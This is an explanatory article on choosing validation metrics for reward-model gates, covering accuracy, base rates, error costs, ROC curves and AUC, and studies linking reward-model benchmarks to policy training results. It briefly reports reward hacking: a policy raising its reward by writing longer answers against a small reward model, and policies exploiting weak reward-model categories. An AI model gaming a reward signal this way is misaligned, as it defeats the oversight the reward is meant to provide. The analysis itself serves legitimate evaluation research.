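# Choosing Validation Metrics for a Reward-Model Gate: Accuracy, AUC, Balanced Accuracy, and Precision and Recall at a Threshold

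## What is a reward-model gate, and what errors can it make?

A reward-model gate is a learned scorer with a threshold. A generating model (the *policy*) produces an output, such as an answer, a program or an image, and the scorer gives it a number. Outputs that score above the threshold pass, and the gate drops the rest. People build gates because policies produce more outputs than people can review, and because many later steps need a yes-or-no decision rather than a score.

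Before relying on a gate, people have to decide which measurements it must pass. Raw accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right, is the usual choice but often a bad one. Explaining why requires a few terms, most of which come from a four-cell table.

### From a score to a decision

One common scorer is a *reward model*: usually a language model with an extra output layer that produces a single number. Developers train it on pairs of outputs for the same prompt, where an annotator has marked one of the two as better. The standard recipe uses the Bradley-Terry model, a 1952 formula for paired comparisons, which sets the probability that output A beats output B at

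$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

where $r_A$ and $r_B$ are the two scores. Only the difference appears. Lambert, in *Lecture 2*, of a course on post-training, points out that adding the same constant to every score leaves all the predicted preferences unchanged. So a score of 2.3 means nothing by itself; in the words of *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026), the absolute value "has no intrinsic probabilistic meaning". (It is slightly worse than that. Both outputs in a training pair answer the same prompt, so one could add a *different* constant for each prompt and the training loss would stay the same. A gate with one threshold for all prompts relies on something that the training never directly enforced.)

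*Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling* (2026) nevertheless recommends models of this kind for thresholding and filtering, because they can score an image without a second image to compare it with. The two positions are compatible. A single output's score can be compared with a threshold, but the threshold has to be chosen using other information, in practice outputs whose quality is already known.

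Lambert explains that developers instead train an *outcome reward model* on single outputs labeled correct or incorrect, and that they combine the probabilities of correctness it produces into one score for the output. A threshold of 0.5 at least has an intended meaning for this kind of model, though the probabilities may not be well calibrated.

The other common scorer is an *LLM judge*, a general language model prompted to assess an output. A typical prompt, from *Small Reward Models via Backward Inference* (2026), asks for a short explanation and then a score from 1 to 10. Other prompts ask for Yes or No. *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares three ways of reading that answer: taking the verdict the model writes, comparing the probabilities it gives to the words Yes and No, or training a small classifier (a probe) on its internal activations.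 The written verdict is already a decision, so there is no threshold to adjust, while the other two methods give a number to which a threshold can be applied.

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, recommend asking every judge for a graded score and applying the threshold oneself. This works even when a commercial interface hides the judge's internals. However, the grading scale limits the choice of threshold, since whole marks from 1 to 10 leave only nine places to set it.

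The threshold is also part of the gate. *Dear Algo* (2026), which describes a search and recommendation system, treats the judge's model version, prompt, rubric, scale, decoding settings and threshold as one unit, so any validation applies to all of them together. On this view, changing the threshold creates a different gate that needs its own test.

### What people use gates for

One use of a gate is resampling, which draws outputs from the policy until one passes. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) shows that when unit tests are the check, wrong outputs that pass the tests limit accuracy no matter how many outputs are drawn. Best-of-N sampling is similar, but it draws a fixed number of outputs and keeps the one with the highest score. It has no threshold, so it keeps an output even when all of them are poor.

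Some pipelines also use gates to select training data. The pipeline in *FineInstructions* (2026) uses a small judge model to rate synthetic question-and-answer pairs from 1 to 5 and keeps those rated 4 or 5. *CuratorKIT* (2026), a data-curation toolkit, has a component named RewardGate. It averages a judge's scores on qualities such as helpfulness and honesty and compares the mean with a threshold, which is 0.7 in the example configuration. For a preference pair, the better response must clear the threshold and the worse one must fall below it. In *RubricHub* (2026), several models answer each query, and a scoring function adds up the weights of the rubric criteria that each answer meets. The pipeline keeps the highest-scoring answer if it is above a threshold and otherwise discards the query.

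The same kind of verdict can serve as a reward while the policy trains. RubricHub's reinforcement learning stage grades each criterion as 0 or 1 and builds the reward from those grades, so the grader's mistakes directly affect what the policy learns.

Finally, a gate can screen outputs before they are released or a human reviews them. *From Solvers to Research* (2026), a survey of AI in formal mathematics, describes a project that ran an AI screen over 700 conjectures listed as open in a database of Paul Erdős's problems, then had human experts evaluate the results. The project classified 13 as addressed, five by apparently new solutions and eight by solutions already in the literature. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) and *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) both describe a two-tier screen for harmful content. A fast classifier flags conversations that touch on biology or cybersecurity,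 and a slower reasoning model examines the flagged conversations and decides what to block.

### The four outcomes

We call an acceptable output *positive* because the gate should pass it. Each output is either acceptable or not, and the gate either passes or drops it, so there are four possible outcomes. The names below are standard, and *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport* (2025) defines them this way for a checker that accepts or rejects model responses.

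| | Acceptable output | Unacceptable output |
|---|---|---|
| **Gate passes it** | true positive (TP) | false positive (FP) |
| **Gate drops it** | false negative (FN) | true negative (TN) |

A gate can therefore go wrong in two ways. It can let a bad output through (a false positive) or throw a good one away (a false negative). All the rates are ratios of these counts:

- The *base rate*, written π, is the share of outputs that are acceptable before the gate acts: (TP + FN) divided by the total.
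- The *true positive rate* (TPR), also called *recall*, is the share of acceptable outputs that the gate passes: TP / (TP + FN).
- The *false positive rate* (FPR) is the share of unacceptable outputs that the gate passes: FP / (FP + TN).
- *Precision* is the share of passed outputs that are acceptable: TP / (TP + FP).

People often confuse precision and recall, which have the same numerator, the number of good items that passed the gate. Recall divides this by the number of all good items that entered the gate, while precision divides it by the number of all items that passed.

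Estimating a gate's error rates requires a *golden set*, which is a set of outputs with trusted labels. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) runs the judge over a small labelled set, then calculates the fraction of correct outputs that the judge accepted and the fraction of incorrect outputs that it accepted.

Suppose a policy produces 10,000 outputs, of which 1,000 are acceptable, so π = 0.10. One scorer rates them all, and its owner is considering a lenient threshold and a strict one.

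| | Lenient threshold | Strict threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptable, passed (TP) | 950 | 500 |
| Acceptable, dropped (FN) | 50 | 500 |
| Unacceptable, passed (FP) | 2,700 | 270 |
| Unacceptable, dropped (TN) | 6,300 | 8,730 |
| Total passed | 3,650 | 770 |
| TPR (recall) | 0.95 | 0.50 |
| FPR | 0.30 | 0.03 |
| Precision | 0.26 | 0.65 |

The pair of TPR and FPR at the threshold in use is the gate's *operating point*. The lenient gate operates at (0.95, 0.30) and the strict one at (0.50, 0.03). The scorer ranks the outputs identically in both columns, and only the threshold differs. This is why Chen and colleagues object to comparing judges at their default settings. Each default is one arbitrary point on that judge's curve of possible trade-offs, so a worse judge can look better because of where its default falls.

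Precision is the odd one out among these rates because it depends on the policy as well as on the gate. Writing it in terms of the others makes this plain:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi \cdot \text{TPR}}{\pi \cdot \text{TPR} + (1-\pi)\cdot \text{FPR}}$$

With the lenient gate exactly as it is and a better policy, one that gets half its outputs right, precision would go from 0.26 to 0.76. TPR and FPR are each computed inside one class, so a change in the mix alone leaves them where they were. (A new policy may also make different *kinds* of mistake, which can move them.)

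### Why anyone would want the lenient gate

The lenient gate has lower raw accuracy than the strict gate, and nearly three quarters of what it passes is bad, but it can still be the better choice if a human expert checks everything that passes. With no gate, the expert reads 10,000 outputs and finds 1,000 good ones. With the lenient gate, the expert reads 3,650 and can find 950, which saves almost two thirds of the reading and loses 50 good outputs. The strict gate cuts the reading to 770 outputs but loses half the good ones. Going from strict to lenient therefore means reading 2,880 more outputs to get 450 more good ones, or between six and seven readings for each. That is worth the extra reading if a good output is a proof of an open conjecture, but probably not if it is one more training example among millions.

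A later check can catch a false positive, but a false negative never reaches that check. Recall at the first stage is therefore an upper limit on recall for the whole system.

High recall alone is easy to achieve, though, since a gate that passes everything has a recall of 1. *WebOverlay* (2026) reports a gate that came close to this. The experiment put a lightweight detector in front of the main model to find overlays on 2,364 web pages. The detector's scores clustered around 0.5. With the threshold at 0.10, it kept every true overlay but forwarded 98.9% of the pages, so it saved almost no computation. A threshold high enough to halve the traffic lost about a third of the overlays. The write-up recommends running the main model on every page and using the lightweight gate only as a fallback at peak load. The lenient gate in the example is useful because it has an FPR of 0.30 at a recall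 of 0.95. With an FPR of 0.93, the same recall would be nearly worthless.

### Two readings of "high recall"

So far, high recall has meant that the gate loses few good outputs. To people who work on harm filters, it probably means that the filter catches nearly all the harmful content. Both usages are correct, because recall is the share of the positive class that the system picks out, and the two groups have chosen opposite positive classes. For a harm filter, the positive class is harmful outputs, and picking one out means blocking it.

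In the terms used here, a harm filter's recall is TN / (TN + FP), which is 1 − FPR. Using this definition reverses the ranking of the two gates in the example. The lenient gate keeps 95% of the good outputs and stops 70% of the bad ones, while the strict gate keeps 50% and stops 97%. Engineers asked for "a high-recall gate" would therefore choose different thresholds depending on whether they measure recall on good outputs or bad ones.

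OpenAI's figures for GPT-5.6 are for a harm filter. The card reports recall of 94.8% for biology and 80.6% for cybersecurity on a deliberately difficult evaluation set, so the two-tier system let through 5.2% of the harmful biology examples and 19.4% of the harmful cybersecurity examples. The card's table of monitor performance contains only recall and doesn't show how many harmless conversations the system stopped.

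Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, point out that swapping the labels turns recall into the recall of the other class, but turns precision into the *negative predictive value*, which is the share of negative verdicts that are right. On 1,000 labelled examples with 83 violations, one of their real judges flagged 63 of the violations and 133 harmless examples. With violations as the positive class, its precision is 63 out of 196, or 0.32. With acceptable outputs as the positive class, the same verdicts give a precision of 784 out of 804, or 0.98, so a precision figure is almost impossible to interpret unless the positive class is stated.

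### Judging one output and comparing two

A gate does *pointwise* judging, which means it classifies a single output as acceptable or not. *Pairwise* judging compares two outputs for the same prompt and picks the better one. *Think Before You Score* (2026) notes that pointwise scores also yield a pairwise preference, since one can compare the two numbers. But a preference for A over B doesn't show whether either output is acceptable.

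The best-known benchmarks for reward models test how well a model compares responses. Many of them show the model one better and one worse response and count how often the better one scores higher. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) makes the task harder by using one correct response and three incorrect ones for most prompts, which lowers the score for random guessing from 50% to 25%. But the model still only has to score the correct response above the others for the same prompt.

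A scorer can rank answers to the same prompt perfectly and still fail as a gate. For example, it might give the good answer 5 and the bad one 4 on one prompt, then give the good answer 1 and the bad one 0 on another. Both comparisons are correct, but no threshold can pass both good answers and stop both bad ones, because the bad answer to the first prompt scores higher than the good answer to the second. Bradley-Terry training permits this pattern because adding a constant to every score for a prompt doesn't change the loss.

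Malik and colleagues found that, across 113 reward models, their benchmark score had a correlation of 0.87 with performance in best-of-N sampling. Because best-of-N sampling compares answers to one prompt, this is good evidence for people who use that method but weak evidence for anyone who needs a threshold to hold across prompts. They also prompted LLM judges both to pick the best of four responses and to rate each response alone, and reported whichever result was better for each model. A judge's place on the leaderboard may therefore come from picking the best of four, which a gate never does.

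## Why can raw accuracy pick the wrong gate?

In terms of the rates already defined, raw accuracy (the share of all verdicts that are right) is

$$\text{accuracy} = \pi\cdot\text{TPR} + (1-\pi)(1-\text{FPR})$$

Raw accuracy is a weighted average of a gate's success rates on acceptable and unacceptable outputs, and the base rate sets the weights. If 10% of a policy's outputs are acceptable, the gate's success rate on them has a weight of only 0.1. The gate could reject all of them and still be 90% accurate.

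Here are the lenient and strict thresholds from the earlier example (10,000 outputs, 1,000 of them acceptable) and a gate that rejects every output.

| Gate | Right verdicts | Accuracy | Good outputs kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 950 + 6,300 = 7,250 | 72.5% | 950 |
| Strict | 500 + 8,730 = 9,230 | 92.3% | 500 |
| Rejects everything | 0 + 9,000 = 9,000 | 90.0% | 0 |

Suppose a team sets the pass mark at 85% accuracy. The lenient gate fails, although it keeps 95% of the good outputs and removes 70% of the bad ones, while the empty gate passes with 90%. Changing the pass mark doesn't help, because any mark low enough for the lenient gate to pass also lets the empty gate pass.

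Compared with rejecting everything, a gate gets one more verdict right for each good output it passes and one more wrong for each bad output it passes. Its accuracy is therefore higher only if it passes more good outputs than bad ones, which means a precision above one half. The lenient gate's precision is 0.26, so it is less accurate than rejecting everything, however much reading it saves a human reviewer.

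The problem gets worse as one class gets rarer. *Robust Classification for Imprecise Environments* (Provost and Fawcett, 2001) gives the example of classes in a ratio of 999 to 1, where always predicting the common class is 99.9% accurate and a real classifier may struggle to match it. Collot and colleagues note that such imbalanced test sets are common in safety evaluations, where the harmless class is often the common one. A gate that passes everything then gets high accuracy without blocking anything harmful.

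### The ranking depends on the base rate

The next table keeps the scorer and both thresholds exactly as they are and changes only the share of outputs that are acceptable.

| Base rate | Lenient | Strict | Reject everything | Pass everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 71.3% | 94.7% | 95.0% | 5.0% |
| 10% | 72.5% | 92.3% | 90.0% | 10.0% |
| 37.5% | 79.4% | 79.4% | 62.5% | 37.5% |
| 50% | 82.5% | 73.5% | 50.0% | 50.0% |
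| 95% | 93.8% | 52.4% | 5.0% | 95.0% |

At a base rate of 50%, the lenient threshold is nine points more accurate than the strict one. It is 0.45 better on good outputs (0.95 against 0.50) and 0.27 worse on bad ones (0.70 against 0.97), so the two tie when 0.45π = 0.27(1 − π), where π is the base rate of good outputs. This gives π = 37.5%. At either end of the table, a gate that makes the same decision for every output has the highest accuracy.

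This matters for how people build golden sets. If good outputs are rare, a natural choice is to collect roughly equal numbers of good and bad ones, so that there are enough of each to measure. On that set the lenient gate scores 82.5% and the strict gate 73.5%. On the policy's actual outputs, at 10%, the order reverses. Neither measurement contains a mistake. They are accuracies for two different mixtures, and an accuracy figure without its base rate is about as hard to interpret as a precision figure without its positive class. (There is an easy repair: measure TPR and FPR on the balanced set, then put the real base rate into the formula.)

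A gate can also fall below a fixed accuracy pass mark because the policy improved. If the policy goes from 10% good outputs to 50% while the gate's two rates stay the same, the strict gate's accuracy falls from 92.3% to 73.5%. Someone watching only accuracy would probably conclude that the gate had broken.

### What each error costs

At a base rate of 10%, the lenient gate makes 2,750 mistakes and the strict gate makes 770. The lenient gate is better only if some mistakes matter more than others. Accuracy doesn't reflect that difference, because it counts rejecting a good output and passing a bad one as one error each.

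Let $c_{FN}$ be the cost of losing a good output and $c_{FP}$ the cost of passing a bad one. The lenient gate then costs $50c_{FN} + 2{,}700c_{FP}$, and the strict one costs $500c_{FN} + 270c_{FP}$. The lenient gate is cheaper when

$$450\,c_{FN} > 2{,}430\,c_{FP}, \quad\text{that is, when}\quad \frac{c_{FN}}{c_{FP}} > 5.4$$

The earlier comparison of the two thresholds gave 6.4 extra readings for each extra good output. This agrees with the figure of 5.4 extra bad outputs, because the 6.4 also counts the reading of the good output itself.

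The same arithmetic applies to rejecting everything and passing everything. Which of the four options is best depends on how harmful it is to reject a good output relative to passing a bad one. If that ratio is below 0.54, rejecting everything does the least harm. The strict threshold is best between 0.54 and 5.4, the lenient one between 5.4 and 126, and passing everything above 126. Accuracy treats the two errors as equally harmful, which is a ratio of 1, so at this base rate it always favors the strict threshold, whatever the outputs are for.

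Real gates have many possible thresholds, so it helps to have a general rule. Provost and Fawcett write the expected cost per output as

$$C = \pi(1-\text{TPR})\,c_{FN} + (1-\pi)\,\text{FPR}\,c_{FP}$$

Now imagine starting with a threshold so strict that nothing passes, and loosening it a little at a time. The *ROC curve* records the result, with FPR on the horizontal axis and TPR on the vertical. (ROC stands for "receiver operating characteristic", a name from signal detection.) It starts at (0, 0), where the gate rejects everything, and ends at (1, 1), where it passes everything. Each small step raises TPR by some amount, which saves $\pi c_{FN}$ times that amount, and raises FPR by some amount, which costs $(1-\pi)c_{FP}$ times that amount. Loosening pays as long as the saving exceeds the cost. On a curve that is steep at first and then flattens, the best place to stop is where the two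 are equal:

$$\frac{d\,\text{TPR}}{d\,\text{FPR}} = \frac{1-\pi}{\pi}\cdot\frac{c_{FP}}{c_{FN}}$$

The left side is the slope of the ROC curve, which depends on the scorer, while the right side depends only on the policy and how the gate is used. If 10% of outputs are good and both kinds of error are equally bad, the right side is 9, so the threshold should stay in the very steep first part of the curve. If losing a good output is instead 20 times as bad as passing a bad one, the right side drops to 0.45, which allows a much looser threshold.

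In the example, the straight line from the strict operating point to the lenient one has a slope of 0.45/0.27, or 1.67. Loosening the threshold is better whenever the right side of the rule is below 1.67. Both ties found above occur where the right side equals 1.67. With equal costs, this happens at a base rate of 37.5%, and with a base rate of 10%, it happens at a cost ratio of 5.4. The base rate and the costs enter the rule only as a product, so a change in one can cancel a change in the other.

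Provost and Fawcett work through a similar case, with five negatives for every positive. The target slope is 5 if the two kinds of error are equally bad, and 1/5 if missing a positive is 25 times as bad as a false alarm. In their example, these slopes select different classifiers.

People often know a range for these costs even when they don't know the exact values, and a range may be enough. In another of Provost and Fawcett's examples, a false alarm costs between $10 and $20 and a missed positive between $200 and $250, again with five negatives per positive. The target slope then lies between 0.2 and 0.5, and the same classifier is best throughout that range. To choose between the two thresholds here, a team would only need to decide whether losing a good output is worse than passing 5.4 bad ones.

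Sometimes a hard limit is easier to state than a cost. Provost and Fawcett describe two kinds of limit. The Neyman-Pearson criterion sets the highest tolerable FPR and takes the highest TPR available within it. The other kind is the number of cases a workforce can handle. An expert with time for 800 readings should use the strict threshold, however valuable each good output is. The strict gate passes 770 outputs, of which 500 are good, while a random 800 of the outputs the lenient gate passes would include about 208 good ones.

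There is also a version of the rule for a single output. If $p$ is the probability that the output is acceptable, passing it has the lower expected cost when $(1-p)\,c_{FP} < p\,c_{FN}$, or

$$p > \frac{c_{FP}}{c_{FP}+c_{FN}}$$

If rejecting a good output is as bad as passing a bad one, the cutoff is a 0.5 probability that the output is good. If rejecting a good output is 5.4 times as bad, the cutoff falls to 0.16, so the gate should pass many outputs that are more likely bad than good. These cutoffs require scores that are probabilities. Bradley-Terry scores are not, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* recommends adding a calibration layer to convert them to probabilities before using them for safety gating.

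A team with a golden set can avoid the conversion by computing the total cost at every candidate threshold and choosing the threshold with the lowest. In practice this is also easier than measuring slopes, because an ROC curve from a finite set of labels is a staircase whose steps have no useful slope. Provost and Fawcett draw a convex outline over the top of the staircase. Thresholds below that outline are never the best choice, whatever the base rate and costs.

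### The early case against accuracy

Provost, Fawcett and Kohavi made these arguments in *The Case against Accuracy Estimation for Comparing Induction Algorithms* (1998). They criticized the then-standard practice in machine learning of running several learning algorithms on benchmark data sets and declaring the most accurate one the best. Choosing by accuracy would be harmless if one algorithm's ROC curve usually lay above all the others, because that algorithm would then perform best at every base rate and cost ratio, and would also have the highest accuracy.

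They checked this on ten data sets from a public repository, training decision trees, voting groups of decision trees, naive Bayes classifiers and nearest-neighbor classifiers to pick out a minority class. Provost and Fawcett reported in a later article that a single method dominated on only one of the ten data sets. On a set of road images, naive Bayes was best for target slopes below 0.38 and the voting trees were best above it. On another set, the best method changed three times as the slope increased. The article also cites a 1997 study in which Andrew Bradley compared six learning methods on six medical data sets and found no dominant method on any of them.

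For gates, the result concerns the choice between different *scorers*. Choosing between two thresholds on the same scorer is always a trade-off, because loosening the threshold can only raise TPR and FPR or leave them unchanged. On this evidence, choosing between two scorers is usually a trade-off too, because neither has the higher TPR at every FPR. But the data sets were small and the methods old, and a strong language model may well dominate a weak one.

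Accuracy is still widely used despite this critique. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (2025) used a language model to help review papers from three 2024 conferences. Accuracy was the most common metric at ICML, a large machine learning conference, and at FAccT, which covers fairness and accountability, with a share above 50% at both. AUC, the area under the ROC curve, was second. At CHIL, a conference on machine learning for health, AUC was the most common.

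People still use accuracy partly because it is convenient. *ROC vs. Accuracy vs. AROC*, a blog post that summarizes a discussion with Foster Provost, notes that two ROC curves don't always have an obvious order, since a curve isn't a single number. Accuracy always gives an order, but so does expected cost, and anyone who ranks gates by accuracy has already assumed a cost ratio of 1, perhaps without noticing.

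### When accuracy is the right test

Accuracy picks the right gate when both kinds of error are equally harmful and the test set has the same mix of good and bad outputs as the real stream. The formula for expected cost then reduces to the error rate, so the most accurate gate has the lowest expected cost, even when the classes are unbalanced. Under these conditions, the empty gate is better than the lenient one at a base rate of 10%, and the lenient threshold shouldn't be used.

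Accuracy is safer to use when the classes are balanced. If half the outputs are acceptable, a gate that accepts everything or rejects everything scores only 50%, so a score of 80% must reflect some ability to tell good outputs from bad. Accuracy also has to be measured at a fixed threshold, so a low score may mean that the scorer is poor or only that the threshold is in the wrong place.

Pairwise tests meet these conditions almost automatically. Each pair contains one better and one worse output, so there is no rare class to ignore. The scorer only has to rank one output above the other, so it needs no threshold. The only possible error is picking the worse output, so there are no separate error costs to weigh. Random guessing scores 50%, whatever the policy's base rate. Accuracy is therefore a reasonable metric for evaluating reward models on pairs, but its use there doesn't justify an accuracy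 pass mark for a gate.

Even so, 50% isn't always the right baseline. LMArena's *A New Benchmark for Evaluating Reward Models and LLM Judges* includes a baseline named NaiveVerbosityModel, which presumably just prefers longer answers. On hard prompts it agreed with human voters 59.8% of the time. The best trained reward model managed 66.6%, and five of the trained models scored below the baseline. A simple rule that exploits a habit of the voters can therefore achieve more than half of the best model's improvement over chance.

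### Does pairwise accuracy predict anything useful?

Reward models come with pairwise accuracy scores, and three groups of researchers have tested whether those scores predict results when the model is used. All three groups used policies of about 8 billion parameters from 2024, which are now weak models, and none tested a gate.

In the cleanest experiment, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024, *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*) used reward models in place of people, because nobody can look up the true human preference for every answer. They trained ten reward models from the same Llama 3 model, flipping a different share of the training labels for each. Each of the ten served in turn as the true standard, with the other nine as imperfect copies of it, which gave 90 combinations. For each combination, they measured how often the copy agreed with the standard about which of two answers was better.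 They also optimized a policy against the copy and, separately, against the standard, and compared how much it improved in each case by the standard's scores.

Accuracy was loosely correlated with improvement, with a rank correlation of 0.75 for best-of-N sampling and 0.61 for PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm. (A rank correlation of 1 would mean that ranking the reward models by accuracy gives the same order as ranking them by improvement.) Reward models with similar accuracy could lead to policies of quite different quality. Using five answers per prompt instead of two raised the correlations by about 0.02 to 0.03, which is within the margins of error.

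In their results for best-of-N on math prompts, accuracy on math prompts had a correlation of 0.61 with the outcome, while accuracy on chat, code or safety prompts had correlations between 0.24 and 0.34. So a high average accuracy over many subjects is weak evidence that a gate will work well for one subject. They also found that calibration error, the gap between a model's predicted probabilities and the observed frequencies, had almost no relation to the outcome, with correlations of 0.17 for best-of-N and 0.06 for PPO. But a gate that passes everything above a predicted probability of 0.5 depends directly on calibration, whereas best-of-N uses only the order of the answers to one prompt, which can be right even when calibration is poor.

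*How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) presents a two-part benchmark called Preference Proxy Evaluations. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the usual name for training a policy with a reward model. The first part of the benchmark contains 16,038 pairs of answers with human votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two anonymous models. The second contains 2,555 prompts with checkable answers, such as math and coding problems, and 32 responses to each.

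To find out which measurements matter, they had nine reward models each choose among 16 responses to each of 8,000 prompts. They then trained a separate copy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on each one's choices, using direct preference optimization (DPO), a method that learns from pairs of chosen and rejected responses. They put the trained models on Chatbot Arena for six days and collected 12,190 votes. The trained models' ratings ranged from 1172 to 1216, compared with 1178 for the original model. Four of the nine reward models had produced no measurable improvement.

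On the human-preference data, pairwise accuracy predicted these ratings better than any other metric. Measures of how well a reward model ranked whole models, rather than single answers, had almost no correlation with the outcome. Scoring a reward model on its weaker categories worked better than averaging across all categories and raised accuracy's correlation to 0.80. Frick and colleagues suggest that a policy in training can exploit a weakness in any one area. On the correctness data, AUC predicted the outcome more consistently, and its correlations were higher even on benchmarks where the other metrics had little relation to the outcome.

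This is encouraging for accuracy, but it rests on nine reward models. The benchmark's reported overall correlation with the results is 0.77, and with nine data points the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 0.2 to 0.95. The comparison also covered many metrics across many categories, so the best metric probably looks somewhat better than it is.

Frick and colleagues' AUC result is less relevant to a gate than it looks, because they rescaled each prompt's scores before pooling them, so that the lowest became 0 and the highest became 1. AUC measures how well scores separate acceptable outputs from unacceptable ones, but the rescaling removes the differences between prompts that would make a single threshold fail. The earlier scorer gave a good answer 5 and a bad one 4 on one prompt, then 1 and 0 on another. Without rescaling, its AUC is 0.75, because the bad answer that scored 4 ranks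 above the good answer that scored 1. With rescaling, the scores on both prompts become 1 and 0, and the AUC is 1.

The published numbers suggest that, after rescaling, AUC measures nearly the same thing as comparing two answers to one prompt. For the best reward model, mean pairwise accuracy on the correctness data is 0.69 and mean AUC is 0.68. The two figures are also within about two points of each other for the other eight models in the training experiment.

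A gate that sees one output at a time can't reproduce the rescaling. A pipeline that draws 32 answers per prompt could, but the top answer would then always score 1 and pass, even when all 32 are wrong. The AUC on raw scores could be higher or lower than on rescaled scores. A scorer may give low scores to every answer on prompts that are hard for the policy, and rescaling removes that information. Finding out requires a test on raw scores, which should also include the prompts that the policy nearly always gets right or nearly always gets wrong. Frick and colleagues reasonably removed most of those because they reveal little about choosing between answers, but a gate still has to handle them.

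Scores on RewardBench 2 had a correlation of 0.87 with results in best-of-N sampling, but they predicted the results of training much less well. Malik and colleagues ran PPO with 17 reward models, starting from a policy that averaged 54.1 on a set of standard tasks.

| Reward models | RewardBench 2 score | Policy's score after PPO |
|---|---|---|
| 9 that match the policy and its training prompts | 50 to 69 | 59.5 to 60.7 |
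| 3 weak ones, with flipped training labels | 6 to 42 | 38.0 to 56.4 |
| 5 with a different base model or different prompts | 66 to 73 | 54.5 to 58.5 |

Very low scores predicted bad results, but above about 50, a higher score brought no further improvement. The three reward models with the highest scores barely improved the policy. Those three had a different base model from the policy's. They were also the best three of the 17 at best-of-N sampling, so a reward model's usefulness depends on how it is used. Malik and colleagues conclude that a good accuracy score is necessary for successful training but not sufficient.

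The base rate also affected their best-of-N experiment. They wanted to include stronger policies, but too many of the 16 sampled answers were correct, which left the reward models few wrong answers to reject. They used a weaker policy instead. That was reasonable for a benchmark, but the result may not carry over to a strong policy, whose remaining errors may be fewer and harder to spot.

*Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), which introduces a family of reasoning models, also found that a higher score on the original RewardBench didn't necessarily lead to a better policy on a chat benchmark. How easily the policy could game the reward model mattered more. With a 7-billion-parameter reward model, the policy raised its reward by writing longer answers, while a 72-billion-parameter one kept lengths much more stable. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), which tests whether reward models can follow individual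 users' tastes, reports that scores on it had rank correlations of only 0.26 with later best-of-N results and 0.37 with later PPO results. The two benchmarks it was compared with had lower correlations.

Not all of these failures carry over to gates. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that a more accurate reward model can train a policy more slowly if it gives the policy's outputs nearly equal scores, because changing the outputs then barely raises the reward. Dividing every score by 100 would cause this problem without changing the accuracy, but a gate would still pass the same outputs if its threshold were also divided by 100. So part of the gap between accuracy and training results comes from how training uses scores, and that part isn't evidence that a scorer would be a bad filter.

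The experiments support using pairwise accuracy to weed out hopeless scorers before spending money on labels. They don't support using it to approve a gate, because every comparison behind these scores is between answers to the same prompt. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) points out that the theory doesn't require this restriction. It also shows that, under simple assumptions, pairs from different prompts differ more in quality on average, which makes them easier to label correctly. Such pairs are also useful for a gate, because if a scorer puts a good answer to one prompt above a bad answer to another, some threshold can pass the first and stop the second.

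## What does AUC tell you, and what does it hide?

AUC, the area under the ROC curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen acceptable output scores higher than a randomly chosen unacceptable one. It describes the scorer independently of any threshold, whereas accuracy and expected cost describe a gate at one threshold.

### Drawing the curve and measuring its area

Take nine labelled outputs, four good (G) and five bad (B), and sort them from the highest score to the lowest:

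G G B G B B G B B

The threshold now starts above all nine outputs and moves down past one at a time. Each good output that passes raises TPR by 1/4, so the curve takes a step up. Each bad output that passes raises FPR by 1/5, so the curve takes a step to the right. For this sequence, the curve goes up twice, right once, up once, right twice, up once and right twice, ending at (1, 1).

Under each step to the right there is a column one fifth wide. Its height is the share of good outputs that have already passed, which are the ones that score higher than this bad output. The five heights are 2/4, 3/4, 3/4, 4/4 and 4/4. They add up to 4, and a fifth of that is 0.80. Counting pairs gives the same answer: there are 4 × 5 = 20 ways to pair a good output with a bad one, and the good one scores higher in 16 of them. (If a good and a bad output have the same score, they pass together. The curve then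 takes a diagonal step, and the pair counts as half right. Judges that give whole marks from 1 to 10 produce many such ties.)

*Measuring classifier performance* (Hand, 2009) also interprets AUC as the average TPR when every FPR from 0 to 1 is equally likely. A scorer that is no better than chance has an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect scorer has an AUC of 1. An AUC well below 0.5 means the scorer tends to rank bad outputs above good ones, so it is worth checking whether the labels are swapped.

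### The case for AUC

AUC avoids the worst failures of raw accuracy. The gate that rejects everything was 90% accurate in the earlier example, but a scorer that gives every output the same score has an AUC of 0.5. AUC also doesn't depend on the base rate, because each comparison pairs one good output with one bad output. A team can measure AUC on a golden set with equal numbers of good and bad outputs and expect about the same value on the real stream, provided the outputs in each class are similar to those in the stream.

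The lenient gate from the earlier example failed an accuracy pass mark of 85%, but its scorer would have passed a test of AUC. If we draw straight lines from the bottom-left corner of the ROC plot, through the scorer's two known operating points, to the top-right corner, the area under them is 0.89. The true AUC is at least that high if the curve gets steadily flatter.

AUC also helps diagnose why a gate works badly. If the AUC is 0.55, no threshold will help much, and the team needs another scorer. The threshold is the first thing to check if the AUC is 0.95.

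Hand considers it an advantage that AUC requires no choices from the user, so different researchers get the same result from the same data. This probably matters more to people who publish comparisons than to a team running one gate, because the team has to choose a threshold anyway.

### Two gates with the same AUC

Suppose gate A's curve runs straight from (0, 0.6) to (1, 1). Its scorer ranks 60% of the good outputs above every bad one and mixes the other 40% randomly with the bad outputs. Gate B's curve runs straight from (0, 0) to (0.4, 1) and is flat from there. Its scorer ranks 60% of the bad outputs below every good one and mixes the other 40% randomly with the good outputs.

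The area under A's curve is the average of 0.6 and 1, or 0.80. The area under B's is 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 1, also 0.80. Their best balanced accuracy (the average of the share of good outputs passed and the share of bad outputs rejected) is also the same.

| | Gate A | Gate B |
|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Best balanced accuracy | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Bad outputs passed at 95% recall | 87.5% | 38% |
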